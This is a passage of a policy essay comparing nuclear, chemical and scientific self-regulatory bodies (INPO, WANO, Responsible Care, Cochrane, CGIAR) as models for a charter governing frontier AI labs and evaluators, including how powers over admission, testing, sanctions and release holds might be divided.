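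#### The insurer and the regulator

INPO can't fine a company or take away its licence, so it has much less formal authority than FINRA has over brokers. Some of its influence comes from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), an insurer that the nuclear companies own together. NEIL charges less to insure plants with top grades. It also requires a company that leaves INPO to show how it will get equally good oversight, and by 2010 no company had tried. Leaving could be very costly, because plants must carry property insurance. A letter from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, NRC (1988), mentions a rule that raised the required amount.

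The NRC, the federal regulator, can shut a plant down. It does its own inspections and meets four times a year with INPO, which tells it about serious problems at particular plants. In the earlier model of cheating, the inspections raise *p*, the chance of catching a breach, while NEIL and the NRC raise *L*, the loss that follows. A struggling plant can expect extra visits and help before anyone threatens its licence. This is similar to the graduated sanctions that Ostrom found in long-lasting irrigation systems.

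### What happened at Peach Bottom

INPO's reputation for toughness comes largely from its dispute with Philadelphia Electric, which ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the history of the dispute in a letter of 11 January 1988, which Austin (1988), Philadelphia Electric's president, forwarded to the NRC.

In December 1984 INPO's inspectors found clear evidence that the plant's performance was declining and told the company's top two executives. The inspectors returned a year later, sooner than normal, and rated the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". Management was so defensive when it met the inspectors that INPO sent another letter, this time about management's attitude.

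The regulator was worried too. In June 1986 it issued a $200,000 penalty for violations caused by operators' errors, according to a later NRC account. In November its chairman met the chief executive privately. INPO inspected the plant again that autumn, saw some improvement and raised the grade to 4.

Late that year, the company hired six engineers from General Electric to make its operators more professional. The operators resented them. The engineers reported the operators' conduct to management, and when that didn't work, they went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on shift.

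The Oil Spill Commission credits INPO's concerns with prompting the Peach Bottom shutdown. INPO gets less credit in Pate's own account, because the shutdown followed the engineers' reports and came 15 months after the inspection that earned the plant a 5. The commission also says a 5 triggers a shutdown, which may have been true by 2010 but wasn't at Peach Bottom.

INPO had more influence over what came next. In April 1987, it formed a five-person industry panel at the chief executive's request to advise on the plant's recovery. The company sent the NRC a recovery plan in August without properly consulting the panel. Later that month, Pate warned a committee of the company's directors that the company's basic approach to managing nuclear plants hadn't changed. In September, INPO again rated the plant 5, and the NRC's commissioners rejected the company's argument that the problems lay mainly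 at the plant rather than at headquarters. The company announced a reorganisation in October. When INPO's team reported further problems that month, the chief executive asked, in effect, why they were telling him this when he had just reorganised.

In December INPO asked to see the files from the company's internal investigation. The chief operating officer resisted, then gave way after Pate insisted that a safety organisation had a right to know the facts. Witnesses had described operators playing video games and having paper-ball fights in the control room, and one occasion when everybody there was asleep.

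Pate then wrote his January letter to the directors, bypassing the chief executive. He called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and pointed out that the company had punished people at the plant but apparently nobody at headquarters. He also asked the company to send copies to NEIL, to the plant's co-owners and to the chairman of the NRC.

John Austin resigned as president on 3 February, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), and other top executives also lost their jobs. In an NRC transcript, Joseph Paquette, the new chairman and chief executive, reports on the company's efforts to get the plant ready to restart. The NRC also fined the company and some of its employees. The company's fine was the largest ever for a utility with a nuclear licence (NRC, 1988).

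Peer pressure alone had therefore failed for three years. The company's leaders knew what INPO thought of them and tolerated it. INPO had much more effect once it took its criticism to directors who could replace those leaders and to a regulator that could keep the plant closed.

### Did INPO make nuclear power safer?

INPO's own figures show that reactors improved greatly. Its chief executive told the oil-spill inquiry that a typical reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*. Automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year to none for the average reactor, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six.

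These measures are only indirect evidence about the risk of a meltdown. A plant that rarely shuts down unexpectedly is probably well run. But raising output from 63% to 91% of capacity also gives the owner 44% more electricity to sell, which is a good reason to improve even without INPO.

Other explanations are possible. The NRC tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. Some owners closed plants that performed badly, which raised the industry's average. After several states deregulated electricity in the late 1990s, companies that specialised in nuclear power bought many plants and ran them more efficiently.

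Researchers can't easily separate these causes, because every American operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, note that this problem is typical of concentrated industries, where almost all firms adopt such a programme at the same time.

INPO has also missed problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, although both INPO and the NRC had been inspecting the plant for years. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused both of not inspecting some plants rigorously enough, and has asked whether INPO can be impartial when the industry funds it. INPO probably helped, since its inspectors saw Peach Bottom deteriorating more than two years before the shutdown. But nobody has shown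 how much of the overall improvement it caused.

### The world association and its regions

The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 prompted operators around the world to found a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989. It had regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. Each centre had its own governing board and sent out its own inspectors, and a small London office helped to coordinate them. In a 2015 interview with Nuclear Engineering International, chief executive Ken Ellis compared WANO to a confederation.

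In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the cooling systems at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. WANO set up a commission the following month to recommend changes to the organization. *Post-Fukushima WANO* (Felgate, 2012) lists the commission's recommendations, which included widening the scope of WANO's work, improving its credibility and making it more consistent internally. George Felgate, then WANO's managing director, acknowledged that WANO had focused on preventing accidents and paid less attention to limiting the damage. Emergency preparedness, severe accident management and used fuel storage had all been outside its scope.

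This focus was understandable, because by Felgate's count human error had caused 16 of the 23 events that damaged a reactor core. But it led inspectors from different companies and countries to overlook the same kinds of problems, and more inspections of the same kind wouldn't have found them.

#### What moved to London

WANO's members unanimously approved the changes in October 2011. Inspections went from every six years to every four, with a follow-up visit halfway between inspections. *WANO expands scope of activities* (Kearney, 2011) reports that the changes also included sanctions for members that didn't comply. Since September 2014, WANO has graded each plant from 1 to 5, as INPO does for its members. WANO also began to inspect companies' headquarters, which might have helped at Peach Bottom.

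London's role changed from coordinating the regions to overseeing them. According to Ellis, it now directs WANO's programmes and tries to ensure that an assessment means the same thing in Atlanta as in Moscow. London and the regional centres also have to undergo reviews of their own. These changes required many more staff. Ellis's interview puts the number at 139 in 2011 and 336 in 2015, although an earlier article in Nuclear Engineering International gives 170 for 2011.

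#### What the regions kept

The regional centres still carry out most of the work. WANO's *London Office* lists 62 staff in London, while WANO's *Tokyo Centre* lists 130 in Tokyo alone. A WANO organisation chart shows that each centre answers to its regional board for the quality of its work and to London for following the common programmes.

The regions also have much influence over London. According to WANO's *Governance and structure*, the main board has three members from each of the four regional centres, plus the chairman, the president and the chief executive. The regions hold 12 of the 15 seats, so London can do little that most regions oppose. Ellis said that turning the regions into "one WANO" had been his biggest challenge. As reactor construction shifted to Asia, WANO considered adding a fifth regional centre in Beijing. World Nuclear News' *WANO to open branch office in China*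 reports that members eventually chose a branch office and support centre in Shanghai instead. This left the number of regions unchanged.

#### What WANO still lacks

WANO has less outside enforcement behind it than INPO does. Its members work under different laws and regulators, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from “Lessons Learned”* predicts that this will make INPO's approach hard to extend abroad. Stricker's *Lessons learned WANO action to improve nuclear safety* lists members' duties, which include hosting inspections and accepting criticism from other chief executives. But no world regulator can close a plant whose owner ignores these duties.

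WANO also shares grades less widely than INPO does. It gives each chief executive a confidential grade for the company's own plant, and in EPRI Journal (2017) its head still hoped that chief executives would start discussing their grades with each other. In 2012 WANO's then president, Vladimir Asmolov, called for it to publish its inspection reports. Its chairman, Jacques Regaldo, refused because he thought people would speak less openly. His refusal to release the results of WANO's review of its own London office is harder to justify.

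Inspectors also depend on what a plant's staff tell them. In February 2012 the Kori 1 reactor in South Korea lost all its main and backup power for 12 minutes, and the station manager hid this from the regulator and his own company.

The reforms also left a gap in the review of plant design, which mattered most at Fukushima, where the sea wall was too low and water flooded the emergency generators. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safety seven years on* explains that WANO's inspectors now use information about a plant's design but don't evaluate the design or recommend changes to it. As a result, they might still not tell an operator to build a higher sea wall.

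### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. By 1990, 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980. Most people didn't distinguish one company from another, so a careful firm couldn't restore its reputation alone.

In 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Companies had to follow six codes containing more than 100 practices, on subjects such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. But the codes didn't specify how much pollution a company had to cut, so a firm could meet the requirement to reduce waste by redesigning its factory or by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress every year and sent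 the association a report signed by its chief executive.

The association could expel companies, but when King and Lenox examined the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, it had not expelled any for failing to follow the codes. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

#### What King and Lenox found

King and Lenox tested whether members improved faster than other firms, using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms. They weighted each plant's reported releases of 246 toxic chemicals by how dangerous each chemical was, then compared the total with what they would expect from a plant of that size in the same branch of the industry.

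Members did not improve faster than non-members. In the simpler models they improved more slowly, with a gap of 0.045 points a year for whole firms and 0.021 for individual plants. A firm's score typically moved by about 0.4 points a year. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant, but that test had little statistical power because few firms joined or left during the period.

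They also compared the years before and after the programme started. The annual fall in emissions sped up by 11 to 19 percentage points among non-members, depending on the model, but by only 1 to 11 points among members. In each of the four models, the fall sped up by 7 to 11 points less among members than among non-members.

King and Lenox suspect opportunism. Firms that polluted more than similar firms were more likely to join, perhaps to look better than they were. But members may have reported their emissions more carefully, or the programme may have drawn attention to the firms outside it and pushed them to improve. The models also explain little of the variation between firms. At most, the evidence shows that joining didn't make a company clean up faster.

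Toxic emissions from the industry as a whole, weighted by danger, did fall by nearly half during the study. Lenox attributed the drop mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

#### Later studies and the industry's response

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger criticised some of the earlier data. Plants were supposed to report how their output had changed since the previous year, but one whose output fell by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80. The two economists used numbers of employees instead, and followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001.

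They also tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. Suppose local pressure forces a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey. The company has more reason to join Responsible Care, but the pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly affect pollution at its plant in Louisiana. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger could therefore estimate the effect of membership itself by comparing plants like the one in Louisiana with similar plants owned by non-members.

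The analysis found no reduction in pollution on average. In several versions, membership increased toxicity-weighted air pollution per employee by 7% to 9%, more than the industry's average annual improvement of 6%.

Without these corrections, the industry looks much better. Between 1990 and 2000, this kind of pollution fell by 11.8% a year among members and 2.6% among other firms. The association could fairly cite its members' figure, but that figure doesn't show that the programme caused the difference. The correction is also uncertain, because it assumes that cleaning up one plant doesn't make it much cheaper to clean up the company's other plants.

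The programme did much better at preventing accidents at chemical plants. The same two economists estimated that membership reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds. One possible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and makes the news, while outsiders bear most of the harm from routine pollution and may never notice it. Peer influence seems to work best when it encourages companies to do what is already largely in their interest.

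The association had invited the public to "track us". PIRG's *Trust Us, Don't Track Us* (1998) tested this by telephoning 187 plants owned by members, and at 39% of them the campaigners couldn't reach anyone to answer their questions. According to King and Lenox, industry leaders admitted that the programme's results had been disappointing. The association began moving towards outside checks and introduced certification by outside auditors in the 2000s. The data in both pollution studies end before then, so their results apply only to the old system of self-assessment.

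### Would the nuclear model work for AI labs?

| | INPO in 2010 | WANO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | White House accord on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | All 26 US nuclear operators | About 120, including every commercial operator | 130 to 160 of about 1,500 firms | Six companies |
| Who checks a member? | INPO and other members' staff | WANO and other members' staff | The member itself | An auditor that the member hires |
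| Who sees the result? | All the chief executives and the insurer, plus the NRC if problems are serious | The member's own chief executive | The association | Whoever the member decides to tell |
| What can happen to a poor performer? | Pressure from peers, dearer insurance, a report to the NRC | Extra help, possible sanctions | Offers of help, expulsion in theory | The accord names no penalty |

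The leading AI labs resemble nuclear operators more than chemical companies in two ways. There are few enough labs that their chief executives could fit into one room, as the nuclear chief executives did. The labs also share a reputation, since a disaster at one could bring strict laws for all of them.

But the labs compete much harder than nuclear companies did. In the 1980s an American electricity company usually had a monopoly in its own area, so it gained no customers when a plant in another state shut down. If the government orders a lab to withdraw a model, the lab's customers can switch to a rival the same day. A lab that saw its rivals' grades would be tempted to leak the bad ones. Labs would also be reluctant to explain their best safety methods to one another.

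Agreeing on grades would also be harder for AI. Nuclear companies can count automatic shutdowns and measure radiation, but evaluators still disagree about how to measure whether a model behaves as intended. An inspection every two years would also be far too slow. Anthropic released two major models within three weeks in September 2026, while a single INPO inspection takes five or six weeks.

The Oil Spill Commission thought oil companies should create a body like INPO, but it warned against copying it exactly because oil companies use a wide range of changing technologies, worry about revealing secrets to competitors and fear antitrust suits. The labs have all these problems too. The oil industry did set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but put it inside the American Petroleum Institute, its main lobbying group. INPO, by contrast, may not act as an advocate for nuclear power. The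 Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, says it doesn't lobby either.

The biggest difference is that no federal agency licenses AI models as the NRC licenses reactors. The export controls the Commerce Department used against Anthropic in June came with no agreed standard that an industry body could help labs meet. The labs also have no shared insurer that charges more for poor safety.

The commission gives two examples of what can happen without a regulator ready to step in. From 2004 the Securities and Exchange Commission let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman ended the programme during the 2008 financial crisis, calling it "fundamentally flawed". Electricity companies also successfully opposed regulation of toxic coal ash and relied on a voluntary plan. In December 2008 a dam in Tennessee collapsed and spilled more than a billion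 gallons of the ash. The Tennessee Valley Authority, which owned the dam, also ran nuclear plants and was a member of INPO. Its peers and a regulator monitored its reactors but did not monitor its coal ash in a similar way.

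## What happened when scientific federations moved power to the centre?

Nuclear companies accepted inspections because an accident at one plant could have ruined them all. Scientific federations share no such fear, but two of the largest have still tried to strengthen central control. Cochrane, a federation of groups that review medical evidence, expelled one of its founders in 2018 and later took over editing from its groups. In 2024 it published about a third fewer reviews than the year before, partly because of the new system and probably also because Britain had stopped funding many of the groups. CGIAR, a partnership of agricultural research centres, tried to give the same people a majority on every centre's board. Three of its 15 centres refused, and one of the other 12 now gives those people at most a third of its seats.

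### How Cochrane's groups worked

Medical researchers founded Cochrane in 1993 to produce systematic reviews, which gather the studies on a medical question and combine their results in one paper. About 50 review groups, each covering a field such as breast cancer, supported authors and edited their drafts. Separate Cochrane centres trained reviewers and promoted the work in a country or region. Many review groups were based in a hospital or university and raised their own funding, often from a national government.

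A British charity owned the Cochrane name but for years had little control over the groups. Some members wanted it to have more, and many participants in a 2009 strategic review asked for group leaders to be more accountable. The charity had hired its first editor in chief in 2008, and in 2012 it hired a chief executive, Mark Wilson, to build up the central office. *Moral entrepreneurship, the power-knowledge nexus, and the Cochrane "crisis"* describes how a few academics who relied on goodwill and small donations grew into an "extensive transnational bureaucracy".

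Peter Gøtzsche, a Danish doctor and one of Cochrane's founders, ran the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen. His centre also developed Cochrane's software, for which the charity paid about half a million dollars a year. In 2015 the charity took over the software team against his wishes. The takeover weakened him, but it also left the charity with little money to withhold from him, because the Danish government now provided most of the centre's funding. Gøtzsche then ran for Cochrane's governing board as a critic of its leadership, and in early 2017 he came first among 11 candidates.

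### The vote to expel Gøtzsche

On 13 September 2018 the other 12 board members met to decide what to do about him. Eleven voted that he had breached the code of conduct for trustees, and one abstained. But the vote to begin ending his membership was six to five, with one abstention. At least four of the five opponents had agreed that he broke the code, so they probably objected mainly to the penalty.

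Four board members resigned the day after the expulsion. In a letter to members, Gartlehner, Hammerstein and colleagues (2018) called it disproportionate and said they couldn't publicly defend it, as the board expected its members to do. Two appointed members then had to step down under Cochrane's rules, to keep the balance between elected and appointed seats, according to *Statement of Cochrane Work Review Group Editorial Base on recent developments* (Verbeek, 2018). This left six people on a board that had had 13.

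Those six considered Gøtzsche's response on 25 September and voted unanimously to expel him. Hawkes (2018), in *Cochrane board confirms dismissal of director at appeal*, points out that his appeal was likely to fail once his supporters had resigned in protest. If they had stayed, he would have needed only one person to change sides.

#### The board's reasons and his

Cochrane (2018) accused Gøtzsche of disruptive behaviour over many years and of repeatedly presenting his own views as Cochrane's. In answers to members' questions that October, Cochrane (2018) cited a 2015 letter to the British Medical Journal in which Gøtzsche suggested that Cochrane's editors might be protecting psychiatrists or drug companies. He later had to apologise. Cochrane also cited his use of his centre's letterhead for expert evidence in a criminal trial, although Cochrane didn't work on such cases or endorse his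 opinion. The board insisted it was punishing his conduct and had no objection to scientific disagreement.

Gøtzsche thought the conduct charge was a pretext. In his open letter, the Nordic Cochrane Centre's *A moral governance crisis* (2018), he blamed a "top-down authoritarian culture" and an increasingly commercial approach. He had proposed banning review authors with financial ties to the makers of the products they reviewed, and he believed he was expelled partly because of pressure from people whose interests his work had hurt. He had also published a harsh critique of Cochrane's review of HPV vaccines that summer. In a later account, *Cochrane Admitted Guilt for Defamation*, he reports that "HPV" appears 48 times in a transcript of the board's meeting. That would show that the board discussed the subject at length, but not that the subject decided the vote.

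The two sides also disagree about the findings of the independent lawyer Cochrane hired to examine the complaints. Gøtzsche maintains that the lawyer's report cleared him, but one of the board's co-chairs told members that it hadn't. In 2025 Cochrane removed its 2018 statements about him from its website as a goodwill gesture, "without any admission", so the title of his article is an overstatement.

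The board's case against Gøtzsche is strongest on his use of Cochrane's name. He had promised to separate his own campaigns from Cochrane's work, and several sets of leaders had complained that he didn't. But the rules were poor. The board later promised to clarify its policy on who could speak for Cochrane and to make its agreements with centres legally binding. It also seems to have had few penalties between a warning and expulsion, which may be why people who agreed about the breach split evenly over the punishment.

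### What the name could do

Cochrane told its members that a federation of fairly autonomous groups was "no longer tenable", and that anyone who used its name and logo had to follow the charity's rules. The charity also owned the groups' websites, more than 120 of them. A centre that left would lose the Cochrane name.

Gøtzsche tried to withdraw the Nordic centre from Cochrane three days after his expulsion. The Danish health ministry had been funding it as a Cochrane centre, and reportedly held back the next payment until it knew whether the centre still belonged to Cochrane. The hospital that housed the centre then dismissed Gøtzsche. In June 2020, according to Cochrane Denmark's *Annual Report 2025*, the ministry attached the centre to a research group in Odense, and it moved there. Cochrane was able to remove a well-known director whose salary it didn't pay because the ministry cared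 more about funding a Cochrane centre than about funding him.

Members had weaker weapons. They could criticise the board in public or vote for a new one, but under British charity law even elected trustees must act for the charity as a whole and can't simply represent the people who chose them. Members were also divided. The Cochrane Council's *Report to the Governing Board*, which summarised their views, found support for the board as well as calls for its resignation. It also found that the dispute had revived old complaints about how the central office and the groups shared resources. By December members had elected four new trustees, as Koster and Burton (2018), the board's co-chairs, announced, but the expulsion stood. (Joerg Meerpohl, one of the four who had resigned, won a seat again in 2024.)

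A more serious threat would have been to stop writing reviews. The charity took in £10.5 million in 2024, and Cochrane's *Annual General Meeting 2025* (2025) shows that 67% of it came from the Cochrane Library, the online collection in which the reviews appear. Volunteers and separately funded groups do most of the work that goes into the library. But thousands of authors in dozens of countries would have found it hard to organise a strike, and most had no dispute with the centre serious enough to make them abandon a half-finished review.

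### How the loss of British funding changed Cochrane

In August 2021 the National Institute for Health Research, which distributes British government money for medical research, told Cochrane's English review groups that their funding would stop at the end of March 2023. Funders in Scotland and Northern Ireland made similar decisions. In all, 24 groups lost their core funding. Soares-Weiser (2022), then Cochrane's editor in chief and now its chief executive, warned in *The Future of Cochrane Evidence Synthesis* that Cochrane could lose half of its published output.

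Soares-Weiser's paper also describes what was wrong with the old system. Since 2018 the median review had taken about three years to go from published plan to completion. The same review group helped authors to write a review and edited it, so critics could question whether the editing was independent. Cochrane had already tried organising the review groups into networks, at about £0.8 million a year, but this had only partly worked because the groups were still not accountable to the centre. Funders also wanted timely reviews on the subjects they cared about.

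In February 2022 the board approved a new structure. A Central Editorial Service would decide what to publish, thematic groups would identify priorities and supply expertise, and new Evidence Synthesis Units would write many of the reviews. Each unit would need about 14.5 full-time staff and produce 30 reviews a year. The centre took control of publication but didn't take on most of the cost of producing the reviews, because the units and thematic groups had to find outside funding.

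The Cochrane review groups that still had funding kept more of their role than the original plan suggested. The organisation had promised not to disrupt them, and 28 review groups were still active in 2024. By the end of that year it also had 12 thematic groups, five Evidence Synthesis Units and 133 geographic groups in 55 countries. From May 2024, the Central Editorial Service handled every new submission.

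#### Why did Cochrane publish fewer reviews?

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews and updates published | 410 | 280 |
| Submissions received by the Central Editorial Service | 645 | 468 |
| Income from the Cochrane Library | £6.97 million | £7.05 million |
| Members of the charity | 10,825 | 10,503 |

Cochrane's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* attributes the 32% fall in publications mainly to the workload at the charity's new editorial service. The figures support this, as the service received 468 new submissions in 2024 but made 451 final decisions, so it wasn't reducing the backlog from 2023. Centralisation lowered output, but the drop may have been temporary, since Cochrane hoped to reach a sustainable level within two years.

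But submissions also fell by 27%, which slow editing can't fully explain. Unfunded groups had fewer staff to help authors, and because a typical review takes about three years, much of the effect of losing funding would appear well after the money stopped. The fall may look worse than it was, since groups that closed in 2023 probably handed over unfinished work that year. A fair test would compare groups that lost funding with those that kept it, because both use the same editors. If output fell equally in both, the editing service would be the likelier cause.

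Income from the library rose by 1% while publications fell by a third, presumably because libraries and governments pay for the whole collection. A centre funded this way could lose a lot of its members' work before its own income fell.

There is less evidence about other effects. The networks somewhat improved the quality of high-priority reviews, but Cochrane doesn't appear to have published a before-and-after comparison of quality, or a new median completion time, for the system that replaced them. On cohesion, Cochrane's *Listening exercise report* found that 30% of respondents didn't understand the organisation's structure and 41% didn't know what support the central team offered or how to get it. These results are poor for a reform meant partly to simplify things, but without an earlier survey it's unclear whether they are worse than before.

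Gøtzsche argues that the central office's mismanagement drove the British funder away, and that the funder's criticisms resembled his own. Central editing is hard to blame, because it came after the funder's decision. The central office had grown before that decision, but slow reviews and unaccountable groups were largely faults of the old, decentralised system. The funding cut therefore looks more like a cause of the later centralisation than a result of it.

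Cochrane has since started to rebuild some of its local strength. Cochrane's *Governing Board update April 2026* (2026) describes plans for a UK centre at the University of Manchester, after members' leaders concluded that Britain needed more people who could produce reviews. In November 2026 Cochrane appointed its first Chief Community Officer to support the groups and members.

### Why CGIAR was harder to unify

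CGIAR began in 1971 as a group of donors. The World Bank, two UN agencies, governments and foundations agreed to support existing research centres, including a rice institute in the Philippines and a wheat and maize institute in Mexico. They later added more centres. Each centre had its own scientists, land and agreement with its host country, and donors could fund individual centres directly.

Donors reorganised this system several times to reduce duplication. In 2010 they created a common fund and a consortium of the centres, and in 2016 they replaced the consortium with a single System Organization. The centres stayed separate throughout, and CGIAR's 2016 constitution, the System Framework, describes each of the 15 as an independent legal entity with its own board. MOPAN, a network of governments that evaluates international organisations, assessed CGIAR in 2019 and called its diverse,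 many-layered partnership both one of its biggest strengths and a significant challenge.

That year CGIAR began a much more ambitious reform, One CGIAR. According to CGIAR (2023), the reform was meant to unify governance, integrate the centres more closely and pool more money. CGIAR then had more than 9,000 staff in 89 countries and a research portfolio worth over $900 million a year.

Legally merging 15 organisations would have meant renegotiating agreements with many governments. CGIAR instead chose a plan in which each centre would keep its legal identity but appoint the members of a common System Board to two-thirds of the voting seats on its own board. On a board of 12 voting members, eight would also sit on every other centre's board and could outvote the other four. Provan and Kenis would call this a network with a separate administrative body, but it would have come close to giving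 the centres a single owner.

#### The centres that refused

Three centres didn't accept the common majority: CIFOR (forests), ICRAF (trees on farms) and ICRISAT (dryland crops). CGIAR's *Approach with respect to non IFA Centers* (2023) lists what they declined to do but doesn't give their reasons. One likely reason is that a board that accepted the terms would have given up control of its own centre. CIFOR and ICRAF also had an alternative, because they were merging with each other and had support from their host countries, Indonesia and Kenya.

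CGIAR didn't expel them, and in 2023 it still recognised all three as research centres. It could hardly have replaced them, because its central body had no scientists or research stations of its own to take over their work. Its leaders had also failed to complete their own constitutional changes. The two central boards approved amendments to the System Framework, but two-thirds of the centres also had to consent, and nobody put the amendments to a vote. The 12 participating centres would have been enough to pass them.

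Those 12 and the System Organization instead signed a contract, the Integration Framework Agreement, by February 2023, more than three years after the reform began. ICRISAT's board decided that April to join after all, and CGIAR reported that ICRISAT signed on 10 October. CIFOR and ICRAF stayed apart for longer. CGIAR's *CIFOR ICRAF and the Integrated Partnership* (2024) records that in June 2024 they agreed to run joint programmes with the other centres and raise money for them together. A centre could therefore get some of the benefits of cooperation without giving anyone else a majority on its board.

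#### What the centres' boards kept

The agreement is a contract between separate legal entities, so each centre still has a board, a constitution and a director general. WorldFish's *ICLARM Constitution* (2025), which governs the fisheries research centre in Malaysia, shows how much power a board can have under the newer arrangements. WorldFish's board has nine to 15 members and chooses up to nine of them freely. Three more must come from the common board or its audit committee, so the common board has between a fifth and a third of the seats, compared with two-thirds in the original plan. WorldFish's board also decides where to open research stations, after consulting the governments concerned.

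Other centres may have kept different arrangements, but the centres as a group were still pushing for changes. According to CGIAR, they asked through their General Assembly for decisions on governance by January 2026, if possible, and expected a reconstituted common board to review the results.

Pooled money gives CGIAR's central managers more influence than their three seats at WorldFish do. Donors can contribute to a common pool or pay a research centre directly for a particular project. CGIAR's *Portfolio Narrative* (2025) makes the executive managing director accountable for pooled money, with the chief scientist accountable at the next level down. Central managers can therefore shape the research even where a local board employs the researchers. Direct funding weakens their influence, because a research centre with loyal donors can do without the pool. To unify CGIAR, its leaders had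 to persuade donors to give up control over their grants and centres to give up control over their boards.

#### What have evaluations found?

There is little evidence so far on whether unification improved the science. CGIAR's *Partnerships* draws together eight independent evaluations covering all three of the organisation's science groups. They found that CGIAR made too little use of partnerships, often treated them as transactions and engaged weakly with national agricultural research bodies. These findings concern outside partners more than the merger, but closer integration was supposed to make working with partners easier. The Crawford Fund's *Strengthening international agricultural research for a more food secure world* still calls for simpler governance and lower transaction costs, which suggests that the reform hadn't removed much administration.

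None of this evidence measures how quickly or how well the centres worked before and after One CGIAR. Any decline since 2025 would be hard to interpret, because the United States, long one of CGIAR's largest donors, cut its foreign aid drastically that year. The refusals and years of negotiation that slowed the start came before those cuts, so they were drawbacks of trying to centralise.

### Would a name or a common fund work for AI?

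A shared name gives a federation's centre power only over members that need the name. Small AI evaluators might need one, because funders and the public have few other ways to judge them. If the AI Evaluator Forum owned a trusted mark and could withdraw it, an evaluator that broke the rules might lose grants, much as the Nordic centre's funding came into doubt. Google and OpenAI would lose few customers by giving up such a mark, unless governments or large customers insisted on it.

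Pooled money would also give the centre more control over evaluators than over labs. The foundations that support many evaluators could pay into a common fund that required certain standards. This would make it easier to discipline a careless evaluator, but also to punish one whose conclusions the fund's managers disliked. An evaluator with its own donors could stay outside, as CIFOR and ICRAF did. Government institutes would be even harder to influence this way, since each depends on its own country's treasury.

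Cochrane's experience also shows a risk of checking everything in one place. Requiring a central body to approve every evaluation report would probably make the reports more consistent, but might create a long queue at first. A medical review is usually still useful if it comes out six months late, but an AI lab may have replaced its model by then. Re-examining a sample of finished evaluations, as Kalkar and colleagues propose, would therefore suit AI better.

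## How can a charter divide powers between the centre and its members?

A charter for AI labs and evaluators could leave most decisions with the members and give the centre control only where one member's choice can seriously harm others. It also needs a quick way to settle disputes, because a lab can release a model while the other members are still arguing about it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic face these choices now. They haven't decided who may join their Standards Authority, according to a report relayed by 李 (2026) in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*.

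### Who should hold each power?

| Power | Why the centre should hold it | Why members should hold it | A possible division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admission and expulsion | Members may shut out rivals or protect friends | Members share secrets and a reputation with whoever joins | The centre applies published criteria; members vote on expulsion, with a right of appeal |
| Test methods | Common methods make results comparable | Different methods catch different faults | The centre sets a minimum set of tests; evaluators add their own |
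| Access to models | Labs could turn away strict evaluators | A leak could cost a lab its lead | The centre assigns the evaluator; the lab chooses a secure way to give access |
| Publication of results | Labs have reason to bury bad results | Details may help hackers or competitors | Evaluators publish their conclusions; labs may remove listed kinds of detail |
| Incident reports | Other labs may have the same flaw | Early reports are often wrong | Labs report privately within 72 hours; the centre publishes a summary later |
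| Money | A big payer could threaten to stop paying | Members pay and want value for it | Members approve dues three years ahead; the centre spends them |
| Sanctions | Members may go easy on each other or gang up on a rival | The centre may punish its critics | The centre imposes small penalties; an outside panel approves large ones |
| Stopping a release | Outsiders may suffer if a lab releases too early | The lab pays for the delay and knows its product best | The centre orders a short hold; an outside panel decides on a longer one |

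The rules for admitting members can determine much of how a charter divides power. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* explains that Hassabis would define a frontier model by a set of benchmarks and treat any company that makes such a model as a frontier lab. Whoever chooses the benchmarks would therefore decide which companies count as frontier labs. According to 李, the Authority would write such benchmarks itself, and its planners don't expect the first round of evaluations to include Meta or many open-source developers. For evaluators, accreditation could supply the admission criteria.

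Some powers shouldn't go to the same people. The Authority's planners want it to certify auditors, and some also want it to add its own tests to those of the US government's testing centre. If it did both, it would be certifying its own competitors. 李 also reports that the planners' list of possible scientific advisers includes Beth Barnes, who founded METR, although they hadn't approached everyone on the list. She knows the subject very well, but she would have to stay out of any decision about METR's certification.

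The power to stop releases can also vary in scope, from holding one model to slowing the whole industry. Hassabis's proposed body could slow the whole industry if necessary, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI*. A hold on one model needs evidence about that model. A general slowdown would cost every lab money, including labs whose models had passed, so members would reasonably want more say over it.

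### The cost of being outvoted

In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock consider how much say members should have. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* compares the harm a member expects from decisions that others make against its wishes with the time and effort of reaching agreement. The expected harm falls as a rule requires more votes, and it reaches zero at unanimity because nobody can then be overruled. The time and effort rise with the number of votes required and become very great near unanimity. A sensible member wants the rule with the lowest total of the two.

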